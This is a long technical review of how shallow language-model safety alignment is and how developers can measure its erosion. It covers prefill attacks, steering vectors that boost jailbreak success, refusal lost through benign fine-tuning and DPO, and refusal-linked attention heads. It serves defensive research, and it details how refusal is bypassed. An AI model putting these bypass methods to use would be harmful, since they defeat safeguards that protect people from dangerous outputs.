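In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, which they called shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Base models, which have had no safety training, can already continue a refusal, so safety training only has to teach them to start one. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote its own opening, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

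The probability of an answer is a product of two factors:

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request and opening)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by lowering the probability that the model starts one. The probability that it continues once started may stay high, and then anything that gets the model to start will usually get the rest of the answer too. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model answered harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

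Prefilling, or supplying the start of the answer, requires control over the model's output. White-box attackers have that control, but prompt-only attackers usually have to get the model to generate a compliant opening. A fix that increases the chance of such openings makes their attacks easier.

Qi and colleagues also showed that the first words of an answer matter when a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose. Fine-tuning on a dataset of summarised conversations raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones, the rate rose to only 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. The same fine-tuning hardly affected Gemma's safety, even without the penalty.

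### What later work confirmed and corrected

Newer models still depend heavily on the first words of their answers. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, got harmful answers from all 50 open-weight models they tested by prefilling the start of the answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found the same weakness in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and in Claude Sonnet 4 when the prefilled text was longer.

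In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the following words well, so it learns little from them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues prove that the training signal at a token shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for that token approaches 1. In the base models they measured, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, so the proof describes a tendency more than the behaviour of real models.

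Other results show that training can affect more than the first words of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. This cut the success rate of attacks that prefill 40 tokens of a harmful answer from 57.0% to 4.5%. But the protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training, and after 500 tokens of a harmful answer it refused only 47–61% of the time, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

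The depth of safety alignment also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of training suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at tokens 20 to 100. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence supports shallow alignment in selected models and settings but does not establish it in all. A developer should therefore measure how much a particular model's safety depends on the first words of its answers.

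### Steering for compliance and for JSON

Xiong and colleagues, who supplied the idea of a safety margin, tested whether steering vectors built from harmless data weaken refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They assumed the attacker could control only the prompt.

Xiong and colleagues built their compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a short refusal and a short compliant opening. They took the main direction separating the refusals from the compliant openings and steered towards compliance at nine layers. For the JSON vector, they compared activations on 400 prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. They added this vector at one layer, with just enough strength to bring the activation to its usual level for JSON requests.

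Both vectors worked as intended. Compliance steering lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmless requests from 9% to 6% in Llama 2, from 2% to 0% in Llama 3 and from 18% to 1% in Gemma. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, both unchanged and using CoP, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the rate to expect if steering and the attack succeeded independently of each other.

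| Model and steering | Plain requests, before and after | CoP attack, before and after | Expected under CoP if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, compliance | 0% → 16% | 77% → 94.25% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | 0% → 11.5% | 77% → 88.75% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, compliance | 2% → 38.5% | 71% → 81.25% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B, JSON | 2% → 20% | 71% → 79.5% | 77% |
| Gemma 7B, compliance | 3.25% → 25.5% | 71% → 93.5% | 78% |
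| Gemma 7B, JSON | 3.25% → 15.5% | 71% → 90.25% | 75% |

Xiong and colleagues describe steering as a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks. Their results for Llama 2 and Gemma support this, because the combined rates are 9 to 15 points above what independent effects would give. In Llama 3, the combined rate is about what independent effects would give. Xiong and colleagues mention success rates of nearly 99% in their introduction, but the highest in their full results is 94.25%, which they round to 95% in the text.

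There is less evidence from other attacks. The researchers ran PAIR and TAP, an extension of PAIR, on only 50 requests each, and only against Llama 2. Compliance steering raised PAIR's success rate from 10% to 20% and TAP's from 20% to 34%. JSON steering raised PAIR's rate to 14% and TAP's to 26%. All four rates rose, but the smallest increase was only two more successful requests. In another small test, compliance steering raised CoP's success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent reasoning model, from 62% to 84%.

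The compliance result is not very surprising. Although the instructions were harmless, half of the training examples contained refusals, so the vector was bound to push against refusal. The researchers also chose its strength partly for a low refusal rate on 100 harmful questions. A developer who looked only at harmless questions might have chosen a lower strength. At the strength they used, Llama 3 answered two more harmless requests out of 100, while its attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose by 36.5 points.

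JSON steering is the more important case because its training data had nothing to do with refusal. But the size of its effect is uncertain. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama 3's refusal rate without steering was 25% according to one automatic judge and 86% according to another. According to both, JSON steering lowered the rate by only 2 or 3 points, far less than the 18-point rise in attack success on HarmBench would suggest. Xiong and colleagues also didn't report a comparison with random vectors, so some of the damage might have occurred with any vector.

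Other vectors with no obvious link to safety have similar effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering towards concise answers raised attack success, and the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of Xiong and colleagues' paper reports similar effects from steering for truthfulness and reasoning.

### Measuring the change token by token

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives each possible next token the probability p and the fixed model gives it q, then

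KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q)

The unit is the nat. Swapping the models usually gives a different number, so the developer should keep the same order throughout.

For this check, the developer needs harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which another model can write. The developer gives both models a request and the first few tokens of its answer, then computes the KL divergence between their next-token predictions, so neither model has to generate any text. Repeating this at every position and averaging over many answers gives a curve of divergence by token position.

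Qi and colleagues used this method to compare chat models with their base models, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. Xiong and colleagues compared steered and unsteered versions of Llama 3 and Gemma on 125 harmful answers written by a Mistral model. For both compliance and JSON steering, the KL divergence peaked in the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off.

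The early peak is good evidence that steering changes the model's predictions at the point where it would normally refuse. It does not show that steering made refusal less likely, because KL doesn't show the direction of a change, and a fix that made the model refuse more would also produce a peak. JSON steering should produce one even on harmless requests, since a JSON answer usually starts with a bracket. The low values later on are not reassuring, because by the twentieth token the context already contains nineteen tokens of a harmful answer, and the two models may agree simply because both would continue it.

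The developer should therefore also measure the probability of a refusal. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses a simple score for the first token:

refusal score = ln(total probability of refusal tokens) − ln(total probability of all other tokens)

The tokens to check depend on the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that "I" began most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers, while Qwen3 8B often began refusals with "As". Checking only the first token may not be enough. In the Qwen2.5 7B refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined, "sorry" was the third token and the refusal itself began at the seventh, so it makes sense to check roughly the first ten.

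Even a well-chosen opening phrase predicts refusal imperfectly. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would begin its answer with "I can't". About 88% of the model's refusals began this way, but this probability was higher for a refused request than for an answered one only about 76% of the time.

### How a small shift helps a persistent attacker

Take an invented model that begins its answer to a disguised harmful request with a compliant opening 5% of the time and refuses otherwise. A fix raises this to 40%. Treating the two kinds of opening as the only outcomes gives

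KL = 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.60) ≈ 0.33 nats

The refusal score falls from 2.9 to 0.4. It stays above zero because the fixed model still refuses 60% of the time when each request is tried once. The fix makes a much bigger difference for an attacker who can retry. The table assumes that attempts are independent and that 80% of compliant openings lead to a harmful answer.

| Outcome | Original model | Fixed model |
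|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening in one attempt | 5% | 40% |
| At least one compliant opening in ten attempts | 40% | 99.4% |
| Harmful answer in one attempt | 4% | 32% |
| At least one harmful answer in ten attempts | 34% | 98% |

The last two rows matter because an answer can begin compliantly without being harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated sampling appeared to succeed 100% of the time, but the rate fell to about 42% in an informal manual review.

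No single KL value is safe for every model. If a fix raises the chance of a compliant opening from 1% to 5%, the KL divergence is only 0.025 nats and would barely show on a graph. But over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one compliant opening rises from 39% to 92%. The developer can compare the curve with the results of steering with random vectors of the same length.

Real attempts are not independent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance of success as unknown and different for each request. In the extreme case, the 5% average could mean that the model always opens compliantly on one request in twenty and never on the others. Ten attempts would then succeed no more often than one. But attacks such as PAIR and CoP use each reply to revise the next attempt, so later attempts can be better than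 the first. A slightly weaker refusal may also make those replies more useful.

### The weaker evidence from t-SNE plots

Xiong and colleagues also tried to show that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. They plotted late-layer activations using t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together, and drew a line between harmful and harmless requests. After compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful requests lay on the harmless side, and after JSON steering 58.2% did.

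These percentages are weak support because t-SNE does not preserve distances. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that data with almost no separation can produce the same plot as well-separated clusters. They also showed that very small changes to the data can completely rearrange a plot. So a line drawn on a t-SNE plot is not a boundary that the model uses.

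The share of requests that crossed the line also did not track the attack success rate. Compliance steering and JSON steering moved almost the same share across, but on plain requests compliance steering gave Llama 3 an attack success rate nearly twice as high as JSON steering did. Xiong and colleagues call the line only an illustration. Their linear classifier, which separated harmful from harmless requests using the full activations, would be a better tool. A developer can apply such a classifier to the same requests before and after steering and measure how far their scores move.

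### Damage beyond the opening

A check on the first ten tokens will miss a fix that makes the model worse at stopping a harmful answer once it has started. Lyu and colleagues found that when they inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal, the model often continued from the passage, even after a long stretch of refusing. To test for this, the developer can give both models the first 10, 100 and 500 tokens of harmful answers and compare how often each one stops.

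A developer also learns less from the opening when a model is trained to give partial answers. A model trained to give safe completions, as GPT-5 was, may begin helpfully and leave out the dangerous details. A fix could make the model include those details without changing its first words.

Reasoning models need a different check because they write a chain of thought before the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B against refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The steered model complied with 39% of them when the original chain of thought was kept, and with 94% when it wrote a new one under steering. With the steering turned off but the new chains of thought kept, it still complied with 48%, so the steering had worked partly by changing the chain of thought. The result comes from a single model, but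 it shows that comparing two models' answers after the same stored chain of thought can be misleading, so each model should write its own.

The first sentence of the chain of thought can matter as much as the first words of an answer. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, the same model refused in all 15 attempts when that sentence contained "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". Its average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the sentence instead contained "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft".

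In other reasoning models, the important point comes later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that some poorly aligned models keep a strong internal refusal signal while they reason and lose it just before they answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding. The KL divergence between the versions with and without safety training peaked near the token that states the decision. With the training method in *SAVeR²* (2026), the divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer. The developer should therefore plot the KL divergence over a reasoning model's whole chain of thought as well as its answer. Searching for stock refusal phrases is a poor substitute, since it found only 36% of the refusals that Yang and colleagues had labelled by hand.

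## Checking for attention heads shared by truthfulness and refusal

Some fixes that make a model more accurate also make it more willing to answer harmful requests. One proposed explanation is that certain parts of the model, called attention heads, affect both accuracy and refusal. A developer can look for such heads by switching heads off one at a time. There is good evidence for the trade-off in one model, but much weaker evidence that shared heads cause it. Other researchers have reduced false answers while leaving refusal almost unchanged or even strengthening it.

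### Switching off one head

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head takes information from earlier tokens and adds its output to the residual stream. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Researchers switch off a head by multiplying its output by zero and letting the rest of the model run as usual.

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, a paper they revised in January 2026, used this method to look for heads that cause hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. They paired each question x with a right and a wrong answer, and measured how far the log-probability of each answer fell when they switched a head off:

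I_right = ln P(right | x) − ln P_off(right | x)

I_wrong = ln P(wrong | x) − ln P_off(wrong | x)

The head's contrastive influence is the difference between the two:

C = I_wrong − I_right

A positive C means the head makes the wrong answer more likely relative to the right one. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, and switching off a head changes these to 30% and 70%. Then I_wrong is ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69, I_right is ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.56, and C is 1.25. Mahmoud and colleagues call heads like this hallucination heads. To find refusal heads, they used harmful requests and compared a refusal with a harmful answer.

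### More accurate answers and fewer refusals

Mahmoud and colleagues first tested two established methods for making Llama 3 8B more truthful. ITI (inference-time intervention) steers selected attention heads towards truthful answers. TruthX uses a small neural network to learn a "truthful" direction and steers along it. Both methods improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but they also raised the attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongReject, two sets of harmful requests.

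The researchers then built a steering method of their own. They trained the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. They restricted the addition so that it could write along only one direction, b:

output = Wz + α(a·z)b

Here z is the input to the last step of an MLP, W is that step's original weight matrix, and a and b are learned vectors. A positive α pushes the model towards hallucination and a negative α pushes it away. The size of the push also depends on a·z, so it varies from prompt to prompt even when α stays the same.

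| Strength α | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Attack success hardly changes up to a strength of −2 and then jumps. Accuracy rises by 11.7 points between 0 and −5, but only 1.2 points of that gain appear by −2. On a test of 800 questions, that is about ten more correct answers, and accuracy had dropped slightly at −1, so the gain at −2 may be noise. A developer who picks −2, the last strength before refusal collapses, would therefore release a fix that barely improves accuracy. A strength between −2 and −3 might work better, but Mahmoud and colleagues tested only whole numbers.

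A strength of −2 is not clearly safe either. It nearly tripled attack success on AdvBench, although with about 500 requests this means roughly 11 harmful answers instead of 4. The paper's examples are also plain harmful requests without jailbreaks. Steering at −2 could already have removed most of the model's safety margin, leaving it open to jailbreaks. Testing plain requests at a somewhat higher strength than planned would show how close the planned strength is to the collapse.

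### Shared heads or general damage

Steering away from hallucination reduced the influence of both hallucination heads and refusal heads. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the overlap between the two groups as notable and argue that it explains why refusal weakened. To test this, they replaced the activations of the top 20 shared heads in the original model and increased the relative contribution of heads that do not support refusal. Attack success rose substantially.

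The result of this test was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen heads that support refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that models' safety often depends on a small number of heads. Disabling 20 important refusal heads would probably weaken refusal whether or not they also affected truthfulness. A better test would compare the effect of disabling these heads with that of disabling 20 refusal heads that don't affect hallucination. Strengthening other heads at the same time also makes it harder to tell which change caused the harm.

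The overlap itself may not be unusual. If one group contains n₁ of the model's N heads and the other contains n₂, chance alone would give an average overlap of

n₁n₂ / N

If each group contained 150 of the 1,024 heads, we would expect them to share about 22 by chance (150 × 150 / 1,024). Mahmoud and colleagues don't give the sizes of their groups or compare the overlap with chance, so having 20 shared heads to choose from is weak evidence that truthfulness and refusal are linked.

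The choice of prompts could also have created some of the overlap. Both searches gave the model two options and required it to reply with only "A" or "B". A head that helps match an option to its letter could score highly in both, even if it has nothing to do with truth or refusal. The 157 harmful requests used to find refusal heads were also ones on which the steering had already produced a jailbreak, so it is not surprising that refusal heads lost influence on them.

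The main gap is that Mahmoud and colleagues did not report how refusal changes when they disable random heads or steer along random directions as controls. They used random features only to evaluate their proposed remedy, which protects refusal features during fine-tuning.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, show why such controls matter. They studied how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters decide whether to answer a question or say they don't know, and identified some components that promote answering and others that promote abstaining. Removing the abstaining components mostly turned abstentions into answers. But removing the answering components had the same effect, with 31.7% of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipping the other way. Damage to a model can therefore make it answer more even when the damaged parts normally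 promote answering. Refusing a harmful request is a different decision from admitting ignorance, but damage could affect it in the same way.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared each removal with removing 20 random sets of components of the same size. Removing the answering components lowered a score for separating answerable from unanswerable questions by 0.17 on average, while removing random components lowered it by 0.069. So about 40% of the drop would have occurred with components chosen at random.

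Mahmoud and colleagues' steered model also shows signs of general damage. One harmful answer begins "I'm't excited to talk about a virus", so the steering had disrupted the first words, where a refusal would normally start. But damage alone would not be expected to raise TruthfulQA accuracy from 14.4% to 26.1%, so the direction must have done something useful for that test, even if refusal broke for a less specific reason. Steering equally hard in the opposite direction would help to settle why refusal broke. If attack success also rose at positive strengths of 3 to 5, general damage would be the better explanation, but they tested only one positive strength, 1, which is too weak to tell.

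A third possibility is that the direction makes the model more willing to give a substantive answer to any question. The paper's own example of a "truthful" response fits this. The original model refused to answer a question about race and crime that contained a slur, while the truth-seeking model gave precise crime rates for several racial and ethnic groups. The figures look invented, since most contain the digits 444, so the model had become more forthcoming but probably not more truthful.

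### Results from other models and methods

The results on larger models add little. Mahmoud and colleagues applied ITI to the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and report attack success rates of 26.0%, 8.9% and 20.6% on AdvBench and 13.7%, 23.6% and 8.3% on StrongReject. The rates show no consistent trend with model size. They give no rates for the same models without ITI, so the size of any increase is unknown. Llama 2 7B refused every plain harmful request in Xiong and colleagues' tests, so ITI probably did raise the rate for that model. The search for shared heads covered only Llama 3 8B.

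The closest independent test found a much smaller effect on refusal. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published at ICML 2026, used five steering methods against hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It excluded any setting that changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. With this filter, steering typically changed the attack success rate on plain harmful requests by 0.8 percentage points.

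Part of the reason is that the steering often did little to reduce hallucination either. However, two of the methods raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one type of hallucination by about half in relative terms, so a useful gain need not cause a large loss of refusal. Siu and colleagues also tried dropping the filter and steering only when a prompt resembled the intended targets. In that setting, steering against answers that conflict with the supplied text left the same model "partially jailbroken". This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' table, where gentle steering did little harm and strong steering did a great deal. Siu and colleagues did not test jailbreak prompts, so even their filtered settings may have reduced the safety margin.

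Evidence is mixed on whether the opposite intervention, removing the refusal direction, makes models more truthful. When Siu and colleagues removed it, scores on a category that includes TruthfulQA changed by 6.6 points, with improvements outweighing losses. But the removal mostly made hallucination worse on their other tests, and Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that it slightly lowered TruthfulQA accuracy.

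Some methods of reducing hallucination appear to strengthen refusal. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used a sparse classifier to find the less than 0.1% of neurons whose activity predicted false answers to factual questions, then multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Amplifying these neurons generally made the models comply with more harmful instructions, and suppressing them had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues suggest that the neurons promote compliance in general, so a model invents an answer for the same reason it complies with a harmful request.

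A later test supports only part of this. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) also predicted hallucinations from a few neurons in two 4-billion-parameter models, but suppressing those neurons changed accuracy by only 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 on another. Of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 were closely correlated with neurons outside the set, so another set might have predicted hallucinations just as well. They did not test harmful requests, so the evidence for the link with refusal still comes from the original study.

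*From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which inspired Mahmoud and colleagues, also found that reducing hallucination made jailbreaks less successful. Its experiments used LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two older models that accept images and text.

These results may differ because a model can give fewer false answers either by answering correctly more often or by declining more often when it doesn't know. A fix that makes the model more forthcoming could weaken refusal, while one that makes it more cautious could strengthen it. No study has tested this explanation directly, but a developer can easily count how often the model answers "I don't know" before and after a truthfulness fix. A sharp drop would be a reason to test refusal more closely.

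### Running the check

The developer should measure each head's influence in the original model, using complete answers instead of letters. They should choose harmful requests that the original model refuses, without looking at how the fixed model responds. Measuring 1,024 heads on 500 questions with two answers each takes about a million runs through the model, but the model doesn't have to generate any text.

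The overlap should then be compared with the overlap expected by chance, using the formula above, and with the overlap for an unrelated task such as spelling, because some heads matter for almost everything. If the refusal heads overlap just as much with spelling heads, the overlap isn't specific to truthfulness. Repeating the search on a different sample of questions shows whether the list of heads is stable.

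To find out what the shared heads do, the developer can switch off several groups of the same size and measure both refusal and accuracy:

| Heads switched off | What a large fall in refusal would mean |
|---|---|
| Shared heads | Little by itself, because these heads were chosen for supporting refusal |
| Refusal heads that do not affect truthfulness | The shared heads are not special if the fall is just as large |
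| Random heads from the same layers | Refusal is sensitive to damage in general |

A more direct test is to apply the fix while holding the shared heads at the outputs they had without the fix. If most refusals return, and holding random heads does not have the same effect, the fix weakens refusal through the shared heads. If the accuracy gain also disappears, those heads carry both effects. If the gain remains, the developer may be able to keep it by leaving those heads out of the fix.

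Finding no shared heads would not show that the fix leaves refusal intact, because much of refusal depends on other parts of the model. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Copying the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention weights. One model, for example, refused 27 of 30 AdvBench requests with the MLP weights and 10 with the attention weights. In most of their tests, adding more safety-trained MLP blocks sometimes reduced refusal, so the effects of separate parts do not add up. A developer should therefore run the same tests on MLP layers, and switch components off in groups as well as one at a time.

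## Checking fine-tuning data and weight updates

Fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests even when the training data contains nothing harmful. A developer can look for warning signs in the data before training and in the changed weights afterwards. The data checks catch some serious mistakes, but the weight checks are less useful so far because training on mathematics and training on harmful answers change the weights in similar ways.

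### How much refusal fine-tuning removes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. The share of 330 test requests that got a clearly harmful answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Harmless data had a smaller effect, with one pass through Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, raising the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 7B.

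More recent results show that the damage depends heavily on the training method. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models on Alpaca, either changing all the weights or using LoRA, which learns only a small addition to them. The table gives the attack success rate on plain harmful requests.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
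|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

Changing all the weights also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples. Most developers would reject such a model anyway. Qwen is more worrying because its MMLU score fell by less than 5 points while its attack success rate rose by 56 points.

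LoRA training on harmless data can weaken or strengthen refusal, so a developer can't assume either outcome. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. But in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

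The fine-tuned models still seem to detect harm. After Guo and colleagues' models were trained on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" also lowered the rate, from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model that had received extensive extra refusal training beforehand, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had received less. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also suppressed refusal in models that take audio but left their detection of harm intact.

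Guo and colleagues trace the damage to the last layers. Copying the original model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 97% of the refusal signal. This is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because the final activation almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore refusal whichever layer had caused the problem. Their ten-example repair is better evidence that the fine-tuned model retained its representation of harm.

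### Harmless data that trains a model out of refusing

The first check is to screen the training data for harmful content. This would have caught the ten harmful examples, but it can miss data with harmless content that trains the model to answer requests it used to refuse.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such data on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took harmless requests that a model tended to refuse and paired them with ordinary helpful answers. Llama Guard flagged none of the examples as harmful. A judge scored each fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data, 2.82 after training on the harmless requests it had tended to refuse, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

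A second experiment varied how often the model refused the training requests at the start, but kept the topics, the answers and the amount of training the same.

| Training requests refused before fine-tuning | Harmfulness score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The natural way to fix over-refusal is to collect harmless questions that the model refuses and train it to answer them. This training data is much like that of Wang and colleagues. They produced their requests by rewriting, so real over-refused questions may do less harm, but developers have good reason to test such a fix especially carefully.

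One easy check is to run the original model on every training request and count how many it refuses. A high count is a warning, though it does not prove that training will weaken safety. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model initially refused every request in one dataset, yet training on it raised the attack success rate only to 17%. Across the nine datasets in that experiment, the initial refusal rate barely predicted how much training weakened safety (a rank correlation of 0.10). The model could apparently learn a narrow rule for the unusual requests in some datasets without becoming more willing to answer other requests.

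A low count isn't proof of safety either, since Guo and colleagues weakened safety by training on ordinary Alpaca examples. They also ranked the examples by how closely the weight change each would cause resembled the change from harmful training, and trained on the 100 least similar. The attack success rate in Llama 3.1 8B was 52.7% with these examples, compared with 76.2% with 100 random ones, so the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

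### Preference training that reduces refusal

Training meant to strengthen refusal can also weaken it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It tries to increase the margin

ln P(preferred) − ln P(rejected)

relative to the starting model. The margin can grow while both probabilities fall, provided the rejected answer's falls faster. Take an invented prompt for which both answers in the pair are refusals:

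| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 40% | 20% |
| Rejected refusal | 40% | 2% |
| All other answers | 20% | 78% |

The margin has risen from 0 to 2.3, so the training has worked by its own measure. But the model now gives some other answer 78% of the time, and that answer may be harmful. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

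They then tried to make two chat models refuse more. For each harmful request in SorryBench, they sampled two answers from the model and preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. If both answers were of the same type, a separate model chose between them. More than 70% of the pairs were two refusals, because the models already refused most requests. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma 2B. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

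#### A score for finding the responsible pairs

Razin and colleagues derived a score that flags the likely culprits before training. It uses the model's last hidden states, the activations from which it predicts each next token. H⁺ is the sum of these over the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer tends to lower that of the preferred one too. With H⁺ = (3, 1) and H⁻ = (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. With H⁻ = (−1, 2), it is −1 − 10 = −11, so the pair is much safer to train on.

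To test the score, the researchers took general preference data and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost, without exception. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the loss, and neither did comparing only the last hidden state of each answer.

Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length because longer rejected answers tend to score higher. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred answers also prevented the fall, but improved refusal less.

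However, the filter has to discard most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal fell again when more were kept. Many of the problematic pairs can be identified without computing the score, since pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of same-type pair alone reduced refusal. A developer can label the answers first, set aside the same-type pairs, and use the score to filter the rest.

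The score predicts that the preferred answer will lose probability, but not which answer will gain it. In many datasets, another good answer gains it, which does no harm. A high score is therefore a reason to change refusal data, but it may not matter for, say, writing advice. The experiment also had a failure that a simple test on harmful requests would have revealed immediately. Developers can use the score to avoid a wasted training run and to explain a bad result.

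### Comparing useful and harmful weight updates

After training, the developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones and inspect the difference, Δ. If safety occupied its own small set of directions in the weights, checking that Δ stays out of them would be enough. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that in a space with so many dimensions, a random update would almost never overlap much with a small fixed set of directions. The paper also argues that fine-tuning updates aren't random and that the directions safety depends on change during training, so the proof wouldn't apply to real fine-tuning.

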